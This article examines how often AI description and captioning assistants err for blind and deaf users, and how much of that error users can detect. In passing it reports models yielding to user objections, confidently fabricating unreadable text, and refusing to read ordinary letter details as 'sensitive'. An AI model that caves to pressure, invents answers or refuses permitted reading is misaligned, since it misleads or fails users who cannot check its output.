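# Reliability requirements for AI perception assistants used by blind and deaf people

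## What the assistants do and who relies on them

A perception assistant is an AI system that reports sights to people who cannot see them or sounds to people who cannot hear them. Blind people use these systems to read post, packaging and screens, and deaf people use them to follow calls, meetings and television. A reliability requirement limits how often the system may make a given kind of error for a named task, group of users and set of conditions. It also includes a way to test whether the system stays within that limit.

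Suppose a blind man photographs a box of tablets and asks his phone for the dose. The phone gives "100 mg", but the dose printed on the box is "200 mg". Or suppose a deaf woman takes a call from her clinic and reads automatic captions, which software produces from speech without a human captioner. The nurse says that she can't take the tablets with milk, but the caption has "can". The answer and the caption are both well formed and plausible, so neither user could catch the error without seeing the box or hearing the nurse.

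The first case is close to real ones. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) includes confusions between 100 mg and 200 mg among the errors it describes as subtle and hard to notice.

### Assistants for blind people

With most description assistants, which describe images or video and answer questions about them, the user takes a photo, gets a description and asks follow-up questions. Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app, works this way. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 blind people who used it in a laboratory session and then for ten days in their daily lives, with 418 interactions in all. The median conversation took three turns and the longest took 21. The app's replies were more than ten times as long as the users' input. Users spent some of the extra turns retaking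 the photo, because the app gave little or no help with aiming the camera.

Microsoft offers a similar free app for iPhone and Android, *Seeing AI*, which reads text, describes photos and identifies products. Envision, a third well-known app, is still running, but in October 2026 the company announced in *All we had, as far as we could* (2026) that it will stop development on 31 December unless it finds a partner, and will then wind down the online features. A final version will keep working offline, without updates or support. The company says nearly a million people have used the app. Anyone writing a reliability requirement has to account for the possibility that an assistant that passed a test one year will be unmaintained the next.

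To study what people ask these apps, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built their own, modelled on Seeing AI and running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks each in late 2024. The participants made 551 diary entries. Their most common goal was to identify something (about 21% of use), followed by reading text, numbers or graphics (about 14%). Two thirds of the use took place in homes. Much of it was low-stakes; for example, one participant, a potter, wanted to know what impression clay sculptures would make on a sighted viewer. But people also asked about medicine doses, allergens and whether food was cooked, although the researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based only on the app's answers. GPT-4o is now several model generations old, so the study is better evidence of what people ask than of how well the newest products answer.

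Manufacturers attach similar warnings. When Apple (2026) previewed more detailed image descriptions for its screen reader, VoiceOver, it offered them for scanned bills and personal records. Apple warned users in a footnote not to rely on the feature in high-risk situations, for navigation, or for diagnosing or treating any medical condition. Reading a medicine label is similar to reading a bill, but it can also be part of treating a condition, so it is unclear whether the warning covers it.

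Assistants that describe live video are newer. On 1 October 2026 Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini Live voice assistant that describes what the phone's camera shows as the user moves it. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, it also gives spoken directions for aiming the camera, such as to pan right or step back, help that Be My AI's users had lacked. Guided Vision too comes with a warning against using it for navigation or in place of a white cane.

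Smart glasses leave the user's hands free, and many of those in use are ordinary consumer products. Lindblom (2026), in *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit*, reported that two organisations for blind people gave 20 pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to veterans with vision loss in September 2026. Other firms write software for the glasses. ScribeMe, an app by a blind Egyptian developer, runs on phones and Meta glasses and can describe the user's surroundings continuously after a single request. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, describe how the developer's sister, who is 16 and blind, used it on safari in Kenya to learn which animals were nearby, how far away they were and what they were doing. Misjudging an animal's distance would probably do little harm in that setting, but a similar error at a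 street corner could put the user in danger.

### Assistants for deaf people

Automatic captions are used mainly in television, meetings and phone calls, which differ in ways that affect accuracy. Television has professional microphones and often a script, though live news and sport have no script and leave no time for corrections. Meeting software has to handle cheap microphones, people talking over each other, and names that weren't in the recogniser's training data. A phone call usually has one voice at a time, but the sound may be poor, and the reader has to reply within seconds.

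Rylo, known until recently as Nagish, captions calls in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, has certified it to do this with no human operator on the line. Rylo's chief executive, Tomer Aharoni, says in Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *From Captions to Context* (2026) that the original motive was privacy, because deaf people had needed a third person to listen in on their conversations. Aharoni has a product to sell, but the privacy concern is valid regardless. The company also wants to convey tone, emotion and background sounds, which plain captions tend to lose.

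In May 2026, Apple previewed automatic subtitles for videos that come without any, including clips from friends and family. The feature is limited at first to English and to the United States and Canada. Previously, viewers of most such clips had no text to read.

Sound alerts do a narrower job. A phone or watch listens for sounds such as a smoke alarm, a doorbell or a crying baby, and vibrates or flashes when it detects one. Apple's Name Recognition, which notifies deaf users when someone says their name, is also a sound alert. Because an alert carries very little information, it can fail in only two ways. It can go off when nothing happened, or fail to go off when something did. A deaf person may discover a false doorbell alert by going to the door, but a missed alert gives them nothing to check.

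Sign language translators are the least settled kind of assistant. Some turn speech or text into signing by an animated figure, and others try to turn signing into speech. Rylo is developing one such tool, Rylo Sign, for occasions when no interpreter is available. People disagree about whether poor signing is better than none.

### The human alternatives

People did all of these jobs before software did, and they still do. Be My Eyes began by connecting blind and low-vision users to sighted volunteers by video call, and it reports having 10 million volunteers for 1 million users (Be My Eyes, 2026). Aira pays visual interpreters to do similar work over live video. (Aira and more than 1,000 of its testers also helped Google develop Guided Vision.) For deaf people, captioners type live speech on stenographic keyboards or repeat it clearly into a speech recogniser. Relay operators join phone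 calls, type what the hearing person says and, where needed, speak what the deaf person types. Sign language interpreters work in person or by video.

Human helpers are not always available or trained for the task, and relying on them can mean giving up privacy. A volunteer who reads out a bank letter, for example, learns what it says. In the diary study, 91 of the 551 entries contained sensitive material such as medical or financial details, so privacy must be part of the appeal of software.

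*(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) presents video of a blind woman, called Laura, searching a blanket for a stain, first with an AI voice agent and a few moments later with an experienced sighted helper on the phone. Both had the same kind of access, through a phone's camera and microphone. The helper spoke up when something relevant came into view. The agent did not initiate anything in response to the video, so Laura had to know when to ask. This is a single case, and the researchers call their findings local. Still, part of the helper's value lay in remarks that Laura had not asked for, which a test made up only of questions and answers would miss. Continuous commentary like ScribeMe's goes some way towards providing such remarks, though describing the scene steadily is different from speaking up when something relevant appears.

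### Differences among users

The word "blind" covers a wide range of vision. Of the 20 people in the diary study, 13 described themselves as blind and seven as having low vision. Some of the blind participants could perceive light, and others had lost central or peripheral vision. A person with low vision may see that a box is blue and has a white label but not be able to read the number on it. That person could catch some of an assistant's errors, but not a wrong digit. Many people with low vision also do not use a screen reader, which is software that reads a display's contents aloud or outputs them in braille. At their request, Be My Eyes made Be My AI read its descriptions aloud without one.

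Users' hearing varies as much. Many people who use captions have some hearing, often with a hearing aid or cochlear implant, and use the text to supplement what they hear. They may notice when a caption does not match the sound. A person who hears no speech can judge a caption only by whether the words make sense and, except on a phone call, by the speaker's face.

Deafblind people, who have both impaired sight and impaired hearing, may depend on both kinds of assistant at once. Some can use large print or amplified speech. Others read through a refreshable braille display, a strip of pins that typically shows one short line at a time. Long descriptions are slow for them to read, and spoken alerts are of no use to them. Deafblind people may also be unable to fall back on listening for clues, as blind people usually do, or on looking for them, as deaf people usually do.

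Some users are signers for whom written English is a second language. American Sign Language and British Sign Language have their own grammars and are unrelated to English and to each other. A person who grew up with one of them may read English well or with effort. People who read it with effort can find even a word-perfect caption hard to follow at the speed of speech. Errors are also harder for them to repair, because guessing the right word from context requires fluency.

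The research covers this range unevenly. Everyone in the diary study was an expert user of description apps, as its authors acknowledge, so the study leaves out beginners who have yet to learn where these apps go wrong.

### How the output comes about

The software behind a modern description assistant is a multimodal model, a neural network that takes in images as well as text. In the usual design the software cuts the photo into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that encodes its shapes and colours. A language model receives these numbers together with the user's question and produces the answer a piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece:

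P(next piece | the text so far, the image)

The program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

Speech recognition software slices audio into overlapping strips, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures how much energy each strip has at each frequency. A neural network trained on many hours of transcribed speech then converts the sequence of strips into text. Many recognisers use the same kind of step-by-step prediction as image description, but work from sound. Others first match sounds to letters and then use a language model to choose among the candidates. Live captions are harder to produce because the software has to display words before the sentence is over, and it may revise them after the reader has moved on.

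In both cases two sources of evidence feed the prediction: the image or sound itself, and the habits of language that the model absorbed in training. With a sharp photo of "200 mg" the image settles the matter. With a blurred one it contributes little, and the formula shrinks to something close to

P(next piece | the text so far)

which is a prediction of what labels usually say. After "take one tablet", the words "daily with food" are likely whether or not anybody printed them. A phone line has the same effect on speech. Older lines cut off the high frequencies that help to tell "s" from "f", and the recogniser's language habits fill the gap with whichever word fits better.

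Older text-reading software often turned a bad photo into strings like "2O0 rng", which were at least recognizably garbled. A language model returns a clean sentence even when the photo is bad, because its grammar doesn't come from the photo. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that when text in a photo was unreadable, their app gave confident-sounding answers instead of declining to read it.

### Kinds of error

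More than a fifth of the app's answers to answerable follow-up questions contained something false. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues count both a wrong seat number and a wholly invented object as "hallucinations", and many other papers use the word just as broadly. Reliability requirements need separate terms for different kinds of error.

A **fabrication** is output that nothing in the image or sound supports. One participant in the diary study asked how to change a printer's ink cartridge, and the answer mentioned built-in braille markings that the printer did not have.

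In a **misreading**, the assistant reports something that is present but gets it wrong. The app gave another participant the wrong airplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding.

The difference between a misreading and a fabrication depends on the photo. If the digits on the tablet box are legible and the assistant answers "100 mg" instead of "200 mg", that is a misreading. If glare has made the digits illegible, any number the assistant gives is a fabrication, even if it happens to be right. A tester who has the photo can tell the two apart, but the user cannot. Reducing misreadings calls for a model that reads better, while reducing fabrications calls for one that detects when the text is illegible.

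An **omission** is relevant content that the assistant leaves out without saying so. Several participants had the app read cooking instructions from a packet, and sometimes a key detail such as the cooking time was missing. Every word of such an answer can be true. No description includes everything, and which details are relevant depends on what the user is trying to do. In a borderline case from the study, a participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. The app answered that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby saw the mould. This error is better classed as a misreading than an omission, because the app denied there was visible mould rather than describing the cheese without mentioning it.

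In an **abstention**, the assistant replies that it cannot answer. This is not a false report, and it is the right response to an illegible label, but it is a failure when the assistant could have answered. The diary app refused to read names and addresses in some participants' letters, apparently because the model treated them as sensitive, yet it transcribed another participant's letter in full, including salary details. The participants it refused at least knew that they had to ask someone else.

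## What a user can check without the missing sense

If an assistant tells a user the wrong dose for his tablets, he comes to no harm as long as he notices the mistake before taking one. The danger of an assistant's errors therefore depends partly on how many the user catches in time.

### The detection rate and the error ceiling

Let e be the error rate, the share of an assistant's answers that are wrong. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those errors that the user notices before acting on them. The user misses the remaining share, 1 − d, so

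undetected error rate = e(1 − d)

If an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, a user who notices half of the errors is still misled by 2.5% of the answers, while a user who notices 90% of them is misled by 0.5%. (Participants in the diary study met a higher error rate, but 5% keeps the arithmetic simple.) The app is five times as risky for the first user, and the developer would have to cut its error rate to 1% to bring that user's risk down to 0.5%.

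More generally, let t be the highest undetected error rate that is tolerable for a task. The error rate then has a ceiling:

e = t/(1 − d)

For a user who can check nothing, d is 0 and the ceiling equals t. As d rises towards 1, the ceiling rises until it no longer constrains the developer. Researchers can measure d, but choosing t requires a judgement about how much harm errors do.

Evaluators have to measure how often users catch an assistant's mistakes separately for different tasks and kinds of error. The same person may notice nearly every misidentified tin of soup but hardly any misread digits on a medicine label. A limit on the assistant's error rate based on that person's average would be stricter than necessary for soup and would allow too many errors with medicine.

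### How many errors blind users notice

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how often 12 blind and low-vision people noticed object recognition errors. Participants worked at home with 15 grocery products, including Coca-Cola, Diet Coke and two flavours of the same sparkling water. They picked up each product, photographed it with an app the researchers had built, and heard a label. Then they said whether they thought the label was right and how sure they were. Each person went through the products twice.

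The app was right 76% of the time, and participants noticed an average of 49% of its errors. The formula gives an undetected error rate of 0.24 × 0.51, or about 12%. This fits the average of 3.67 wrong labels each participant accepted in 30 trials.

Users' detection rates vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. If the tolerable rate of undetected errors is 0.5%, a user with average detection needs an assistant with an error rate of about 1%. A user one standard deviation below the average, who notices 17% of errors, needs an assistant with an error rate of 0.6%. A requirement based on the average would therefore leave such users with more undetected errors than the tolerable rate.

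The participants' certainty was little help in spotting errors, since they were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong label and 90% of those where they accepted a right one. They didn't improve with practice either, noticing 51% of errors the first time and 46% the second, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Yet eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

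The experiment was harder than daily life because several of the products felt alike, but easier because the participants had heard a list of the 15 products and knew that their job was to look for mistakes. Hong and Kacorri also interviewed the participants about the apps they already used. In nine of the 20 pairings of participant and app, the participants said they never checked the output. One said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it".

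The app was also of an older type that could only name one of the 15 products or say "Don't know". Today's description assistants write whole sentences, and there is reason to expect users to detect a smaller share of their errors, even if they make fewer. Suppose that half of an old text reader's errors are garbled strings, which everybody notices, and the rest are plausible wrong words, which nobody notices. If the error rate is 5%, the undetected error rate is 2.5%. A better language model then eliminates the garbled strings. The error rate falls to 2.5%, but the detection rate falls from 50% to zero. The user is misled as often as before, although a developer who reports only the error rate will seem to have made the product safer.

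### Touch, smell and context

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the United States about how they check their apps' output. Before the interviews, in September and October 2023, the researchers asked each person for three examples of using an app, covering answers the person trusted, doubted or was unsure about. All 26 used Seeing AI but only seven used Be My AI, so they mostly described experiences with earlier software.

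Many participants checked by touch. One participant's app described a packet as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the participant could feel three corn cobs through the wrapping. Another didn't believe an app that called a shirt light blue, because the fabric felt like that of the lavender one. A third shook tins to tell beans from corn by sound. Such checks work when the app mistakes an item for something that would feel or sound different. They could not distinguish Coca-Cola from Diet Coke in Hong and Kacorri's experiment, and they are useless for print because it is flat.

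Smell can help a blind user catch some errors but not others. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) lists typical errors that include mistaking a cleaning product for shampoo and "6mg" for "8mg". A user might well catch the first by opening the bottle, but not the second, because the two doses smell the same.

People use context to check text. Alharbi and colleagues' participants knew that "dot corn" in a web address meant "dot com" and that "Heetos" were Cheetos. When Be My AI gave a bag of salad an expiry date of February 2024, a participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study knew that it couldn't be that old. But context exposes only implausible errors. Seeing AI gave one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants a deadline of 1 October for some paperwork. The date on the document was "10/01", meaning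 10 January, but an October deadline sounded plausible. Because language models favour likely words, their mistakes will tend to be plausible too.

Context can also lead a user to doubt a correct answer. A teacher in the same study did not believe Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, because they had never come across one in a staff room. A colleague confirmed that the machine was there.

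Sometimes a user can test an answer by acting on it. The same teacher asked Be My AI for the extension number printed on an office phone, dialled it and reached the school counsellor instead. The call was a good check because the telephone network is independent of the camera and the model, and a wrong number led only to an awkward conversation. The man with the tablets can't safely test his dose by taking it.

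All of these methods start from something the assistant has said, so they do little to reveal omissions. Some of Alharbi and colleagues' participants complained that Seeing AI read out the text of forms without mentioning the checkboxes or blank spaces. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a study where 10 blind and low-vision people worked with scripted descriptions of 3D models, read by sighted researchers playing an AI assistant. The participants could ask questions, and they rebuilt the models in clay. They got a fair general impression of the models but struggled to specify changes, because they needed to know about features they hadn't known to ask about.

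### Another photo

If a photo is blurred or misses the label, the user can take another. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, additional photos resolved 66% of cases where the necessary information was missing or unreadable. One person interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer "bottle" if it comes up three times.

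Repetition of this kind is good evidence against errors caused by problems with the photo, such as glare or a bad angle, but weak evidence against errors caused by the model. A model that cannot interpret the layout of a washing machine's dial may misread it from every angle. A few of Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to verify.

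Users also challenge an answer without taking a new photo. Be My AI read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, and the participant asked whether the label said $69.99. The app gave correct information after challenges like this one, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether it had re-examined the image or just agreed with the user. An assistant that gives way whenever a user objects will also abandon correct answers, so a changed answer is very weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

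### A second app

Many blind people run the same picture through another app. How much this helps depends on how often the second app repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose that two apps each get 50 out of 1,000 photos wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second app will be wrong on about 5% of the photos that the first gets wrong, which is 2.5 photos. If both run on the same model, they might give the same wrong answer on 45. (The 45 is an assumption, chosen to show the effect.)

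| Out of 1,000 photos | Unrelated errors | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Both apps right | 902.5 | 945 |
| One right, one wrong | 95 | 10 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 2.5 at most | 45 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.3% at most | 4.5% |

If the two apps' errors are unrelated, comparing their answers exposes at least 95% of the first app's mistakes and cuts its undetected error rate from 5% to 0.25% or less. If the apps share a model, the comparison exposes 10% of the mistakes and leaves an undetected error rate of 4.5%. Worse, the apps then agree on 990 of the 1,000 photos, and each agreement makes the user more confident in an answer that is almost as likely to be wrong as it was before the comparison.

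A second app may repeat the first one's errors. Ten of the 15 blind people in Chen and colleagues' study had used both Be My AI and ChatGPT, which both ran on OpenAI models. Apps from different companies may share errors too, because their developers train on similar material. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on standard sets of questions about images. Their errors overlapped so much that, in a vote, the 17 were equivalent to only about 2.5 to 3.6 independent models. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the best model was right but a majority that shared an error outvoted it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models ignored the relevant part of the image and gave the same confident wrong answer. Models that have learned similar language patterns will tend to make the same guess when they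 ignore the image or can't make it out.

How useful a second app is as a check depends on how often it is wrong when the first is wrong, and how often the two then give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) estimated the second rate for text questions with four possible answers. Across 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models. If a second app is wrong on half of the first app's errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the first app's errors and exposes the other 70% by disagreeing.

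How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on which two are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this as the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of those in which at least one is wrong. The share ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs tested on difficult science questions. A blind person choosing a second app has no practical way to find out how high it is for a given pair.

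Adding more models does not remove the difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

Disagreement between descriptions is still useful as a warning, even if it does not reveal the right answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking 15 participants to look for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. Participants saw a single description, a list of nine (three each from three companies' models), or a merged version of the nine with a summary of where they agreed and differed. They viewed each format the same number of times. They correctly flagged 7 false claims with the single description, 42 with the list and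 63 with the merged version. False alarms also increased, from 5 with the single description to 17 with the list and 13 with the merged version. One participant doubted a correct figure for Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

These counts don't give a detection rate, because Chen and colleagues do not report how many false claims the descriptions contained, and nine descriptions will contain more than one description does. The total of 7 is still strikingly low for 45 viewings of images that the researchers chose for their difficulty, by people whose task was to find faults. When participants had several descriptions to compare, they based nearly all of their flags on inconsistency, so they would probably have missed an error that all three models made.

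### Sighted help, stakes and self-blame

A sighted person who looks at the label catches most of these errors, including omissions. Asking someone takes time and gives up privacy, so people do it selectively. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees double-checks anything to do with medicine but doesn't care whether a can of soda is Coke or Pepsi. Another stops using the app and calls a human volunteer when it behaves oddly with money or a document. Sakib and colleagues had interviewed only six people at that point, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants similarly trusted Be My AI with food and clothing and went to a sighted person about medication.

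Users therefore catch a larger share of errors when the stakes are higher, as long as they know the stakes. The difference between regular Coke and Diet Coke, for example, matters to someone with diabetes. New users may also trust the app before they have learned its weaknesses. In a study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, one participant who had never used such an assistant had no trouble trusting it, and another assumed that it would never invent information about a package.

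Users who notice that something is wrong often blame themselves. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees said, meaning that a bad photo gets a bad answer. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study wondered whether their own picture-taking had caused the inaccuracy. Such users may often be right, since blurred and badly framed photos do cause errors. But a user who can't see the photo can't tell whether the error came from the photo or from the app's reading of it. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) notes that most apps give users little support in understanding errors.

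Users who blame themselves for a bad result tend to take another photo, which may fix the immediate problem but keeps them from learning which tasks the app does badly. They also don't complain to the developer about what they take to be their own mistake, so complaints will understate the product's faults.

### Captions, alerts and signing

Deaf users have other clues, such as the speaker's face. The woman phoning her clinic has fewer clues than she would in the consulting room, because she can't see the nurse.

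Lip movements are a useful check on captions because background noise and a bad microphone do not affect them. But many sounds look alike on the lips. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" are practically identical, "fifteen" is easy to confuse with "fifty", and the "t" that distinguishes "can't" from "can" is made behind the teeth. Captions also appear slightly after the speech, so the user has to remember the lip movements while reading. In a video meeting, the speaker's face may be tiny or their camera may be off.

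A user with some residual hearing can notice when a caption drops a phrase or doesn't match the rhythm of the speech. Hearing loss is often worst at high frequencies, which carry consonants such as "s", "f" and "t". A poor phone line removes the same consonants before they reach the recogniser. The listener and the software then miss the same sounds, just as two apps that share a model can make the same mistakes.

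Context helps users notice errors in captions, as it does in printed text. A nonsense word in the middle of a sentence stands out, at least to a fluent reader. An error that leaves a plausible sentence is harder to notice, such as "You can take the tablets with milk" when the speaker said "can't."

In conversation, a deaf person can question the source, unlike a blind person reading a label. Asking the speaker to repeat the sentence helps if a passing noise caused the error. Asking for different words is better, since the recogniser may get the same words wrong again. Better still, a deaf patient can repeat a nurse's instruction back, asking, "So I should avoid milk?" She can do this without suspecting an error, and the nurse, who knows the answer, does the checking. Nobody can question a television newsreader this way, and in a meeting people may hesitate to interrupt more than once or twice.

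Users of sound alerts and sign language translators have fewer ways to check for errors. Alharbi and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people identified false alerts by asking hearing people they trusted. This method doesn't catch missed alerts, because nothing prompts the user to ask. A deaf signer who uses software to turn signing into speech cannot hear the output, and learns of a mistake only if the listener's reply makes no sense.

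This evidence does not give a detection rate for deaf users, and the figures for blind users cannot stand in for one. Hong and Kacorri mention an earlier finding that people miss more than half of speech recognition errors when they have no visual cues, but it comes from blind people reviewing recognised speech. A deaf reader sees the spelling and may see the speaker, so the rate could be quite different. It will also differ between someone with a hearing aid in a quiet room and someone who hears nothing on a phone call. For the second person, the cautious assumption is that d is zero for any error that leaves a sensible sentence, so the ceiling on such errors equals the tolerable rate.

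### Whether other people check

One objection is that sighted and hearing people seldom check either. They accept what a chatbot tells them about a photo and half-listen to announcements. If they also catch few errors, requiring developers to meet a lower error rate for blind and deaf users seems unfair.

The detection rate is the chance that the user checks at all multiplied by the chance that a check exposes the error. The objection concerns the first factor. Blind users may well check more often than sighted ones, since many of Alharbi and colleagues' participants had learned from experience where their apps went wrong. But the missing sense lowers the second factor. Suppose that a sighted and a blind person each check 90% of medicine labels. The sighted person catches practically every error by looking at the box, for a detection rate of about 90%. If the blind person's checks expose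 half of the errors, the rate is 45%. If the tolerable rate of undetected errors is 0.5%, the sighted person can use an assistant that misreads 5% of labels, while the blind person needs one that misreads no more than about 0.9%.

Checking also takes a sighted person almost no effort. Someone holding the tablet box may notice "200 mg" without trying to check anything. Sakib and colleagues point out that a sighted user can interrupt an AI agent that is about to confirm the wrong purchase, while a blind user may learn of the mistake only when it can't be undone.

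Other people can also catch errors on a user's behalf. Alharbi and colleagues recall that Twitter users noticed the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white people. Most users had presumably never examined a crop, but they benefited from the few who did. When only a blind person hears a description, nobody else can notice its errors.

The objection does succeed for casual uses. If neither a sighted nor a blind person would bother to check which soda is in the can, the ability to check gives no reason for a stricter limit. The reply also applies to people who can see and hear. A sighted tourist who can't read Japanese and uses a translation app on a Japanese medicine label can check no more of the answer than the blind man with his tablets, so the same limit should apply.

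## How often image descriptions are wrong

A limit on the error rate is of little use until someone measures the rate for a real assistant. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues at Cornell University have come closest to doing this in daily life, with the diary study already mentioned. Their app used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### The Cornell diary study

The app first described each photo in one sentence, and the user could then ask questions about it. Participants asked 626 questions across 375 of the 551 diary entries. The researchers compared the app's output with the photos. To keep the scoring consistent, three of them scored two participants' diaries together before dividing up the rest, and one reviewed all the scores at the end.

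Of the 550 first descriptions from the app that were scored for accuracy, 505 (91.8%) contained nothing false, 41 had one false detail and four had more than one. One of those four called a charger for watch batteries a dial for adjusting volume or light.

For each question, the researchers first decided whether the photo had enough information to answer it. In 77 cases it did not, for instance because the photo was too blurred or cut off the relevant part. They sorted the app's responses to the other 549 questions into seven groups.

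| Response | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6% |
| Partly false | 43 | 8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14% |
| Abstained | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 1% |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3% |

The app therefore said something false in response to 122 of the 549 questions, or 22.2%, which is the figure the researchers report. The error rate e used earlier is higher because it excludes abstentions and technical failures. Of the 468 questions the app answered, it got 26% at least partly wrong.

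The 77 unanswerable questions matter more, because any definite answer to one of them is a fabrication, but the published scores exclude them. If the app abstained on all 77, it gave false answers to 19% of the full 626 questions, and if it abstained on none, to 32%. The true figure is unlikely to be as low as 19%, since the app tended to answer confidently when text was unreadable.

Text and graphics were the most common subject of questions, and the app did worst on them. It gave false information on 54 of 156 such questions (34.6%) and abstained on 28, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. Only 64 answers contained no false information, and some of those were incomplete. So 46% of the answers it did give contained false information. A user who noticed nine out of ten of these errors would still miss an error in nearly 5% of the answers. Many of the errors were in numbers,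 such as oven temperatures, cooking times, portions and doses.

The app did better on other subjects, correctly answering 58% of questions about what something was, 68% of requests to confirm something and 77% of questions about visual features such as colour. Many of the requests for confirmation need only a yes or no, and guessing would get about half of those right, so the 68% is less impressive than it looks. Nearly a third of the responses to questions about location contained errors, but there were only 21 such questions, too few for a reliable rate.

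The same model described photos very well but answered questions about them very badly. One reason is that a description doesn't have to cover everything in the photo. It can mention a box of tablets on a table and leave out the small print, but the model has to read the small print to answer a question about it. Participants also tended to ask about whatever the description had left out, which was often the hardest part of the picture.

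The length of the description matters too. The researchers had instructed the model to keep to one sentence, which leaves room for only a few claims. Suppose that a longer description makes five times as many claims, each as likely to be right as before, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the whole description is free of errors is then

0.918⁵ ≈ 0.65

so about 35% of descriptions would contain something false, compared with 8% of the short ones. Commercial apps are often much wordier than one sentence. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' diaries, the median length of Be My AI's responses was 160 words per interaction. The 91.8% should not be read as a forecast for such an app.

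These percentages also depend on what a few people happened to photograph. One participant asked six questions during the study and another asked 65.

### Apps before language models

The Cornell group had run a similar diary study before, with an app that used Microsoft's older captioning models. Only 101 of 316 descriptions (32%) got the top score. The rise from 32% to 92% must partly reflect better models, but the two studies also scored descriptions differently. In the earlier study, the top score went to descriptions that matched how a human would describe the scene. In the later one, it went to any description that contained nothing false, even if it left things out. For a photo of a box of tablets, "a box on a table" would get full marks in the later study but might well lose points in the earlier one for not saying what the box contained.

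Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also cite an older test of text reading by Granquist and colleagues. Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera that reads text aloud, read 100% of the words correctly on flat print such as magazines but only 13% on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Today's models do better, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on averages. A test set with equal numbers of words from magazines and pill bottles would have given those products a score of about 57%, which is far from their accuracy on either.

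### Benchmarks built around blind users

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, which researchers use to compare models. Most image benchmarks use clear, well-framed pictures. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that anyone can download, on tasks chosen after a survey of 106 people with visual impairments. One task used VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from blind people.

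VizWiz has ten human answers for each question. If n of the ten people gave the same answer as the model, the model's score for that question is roughly

min(n/3, 1)

so an answer that three people gave gets full credit. For a photo of a book, nine people gave the title as "dog years" and one as "dog years: memoir". A model that gives the second answer gets about a third of a point, although nothing in the answer is false. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers would mislead a user, and it isn't comparable with the Cornell percentages.

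The models scored between 40% and 76% on the English questions. Karamolegkou and colleagues then translated 500 of the questions into 34 other languages. PaliGemma, the best model in English, fell from 76% to 17% on the translated questions. Qwen2-VL scored 62% in English and did best in the other languages, with 45%. PaliGemma and the runner-up in English had both been trained on VizWiz questions, which probably inflated their English scores. The models did about as badly in widely spoken languages as in rare ones.

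Part of the drop comes from the scoring. The researchers translated the reference answers as well as the questions, so a model that correctly read "Dog Years" on the cover but gave the title in English would get no credit for the Greek version of the question. The models with the largest drops often replied in English. Such a reply is useless to a Greek speaker who knows no English, even if the model read the photo correctly. The test also changes only the language of the question, so it gives little evidence of how well the models read a Greek medicine label.

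The benchmark includes questions about videos that don't show enough for an answer. One asks what is written on a parcel. The correct answer is that the video doesn't show this, but in the researchers' example the model answers "Amazon". That is a plausible guess for any parcel, and a blind person waiting for several deliveries would have no reason to doubt it. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, said in an interview in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) that the hardest questions got the most confident answers, even when the material was insufficient.

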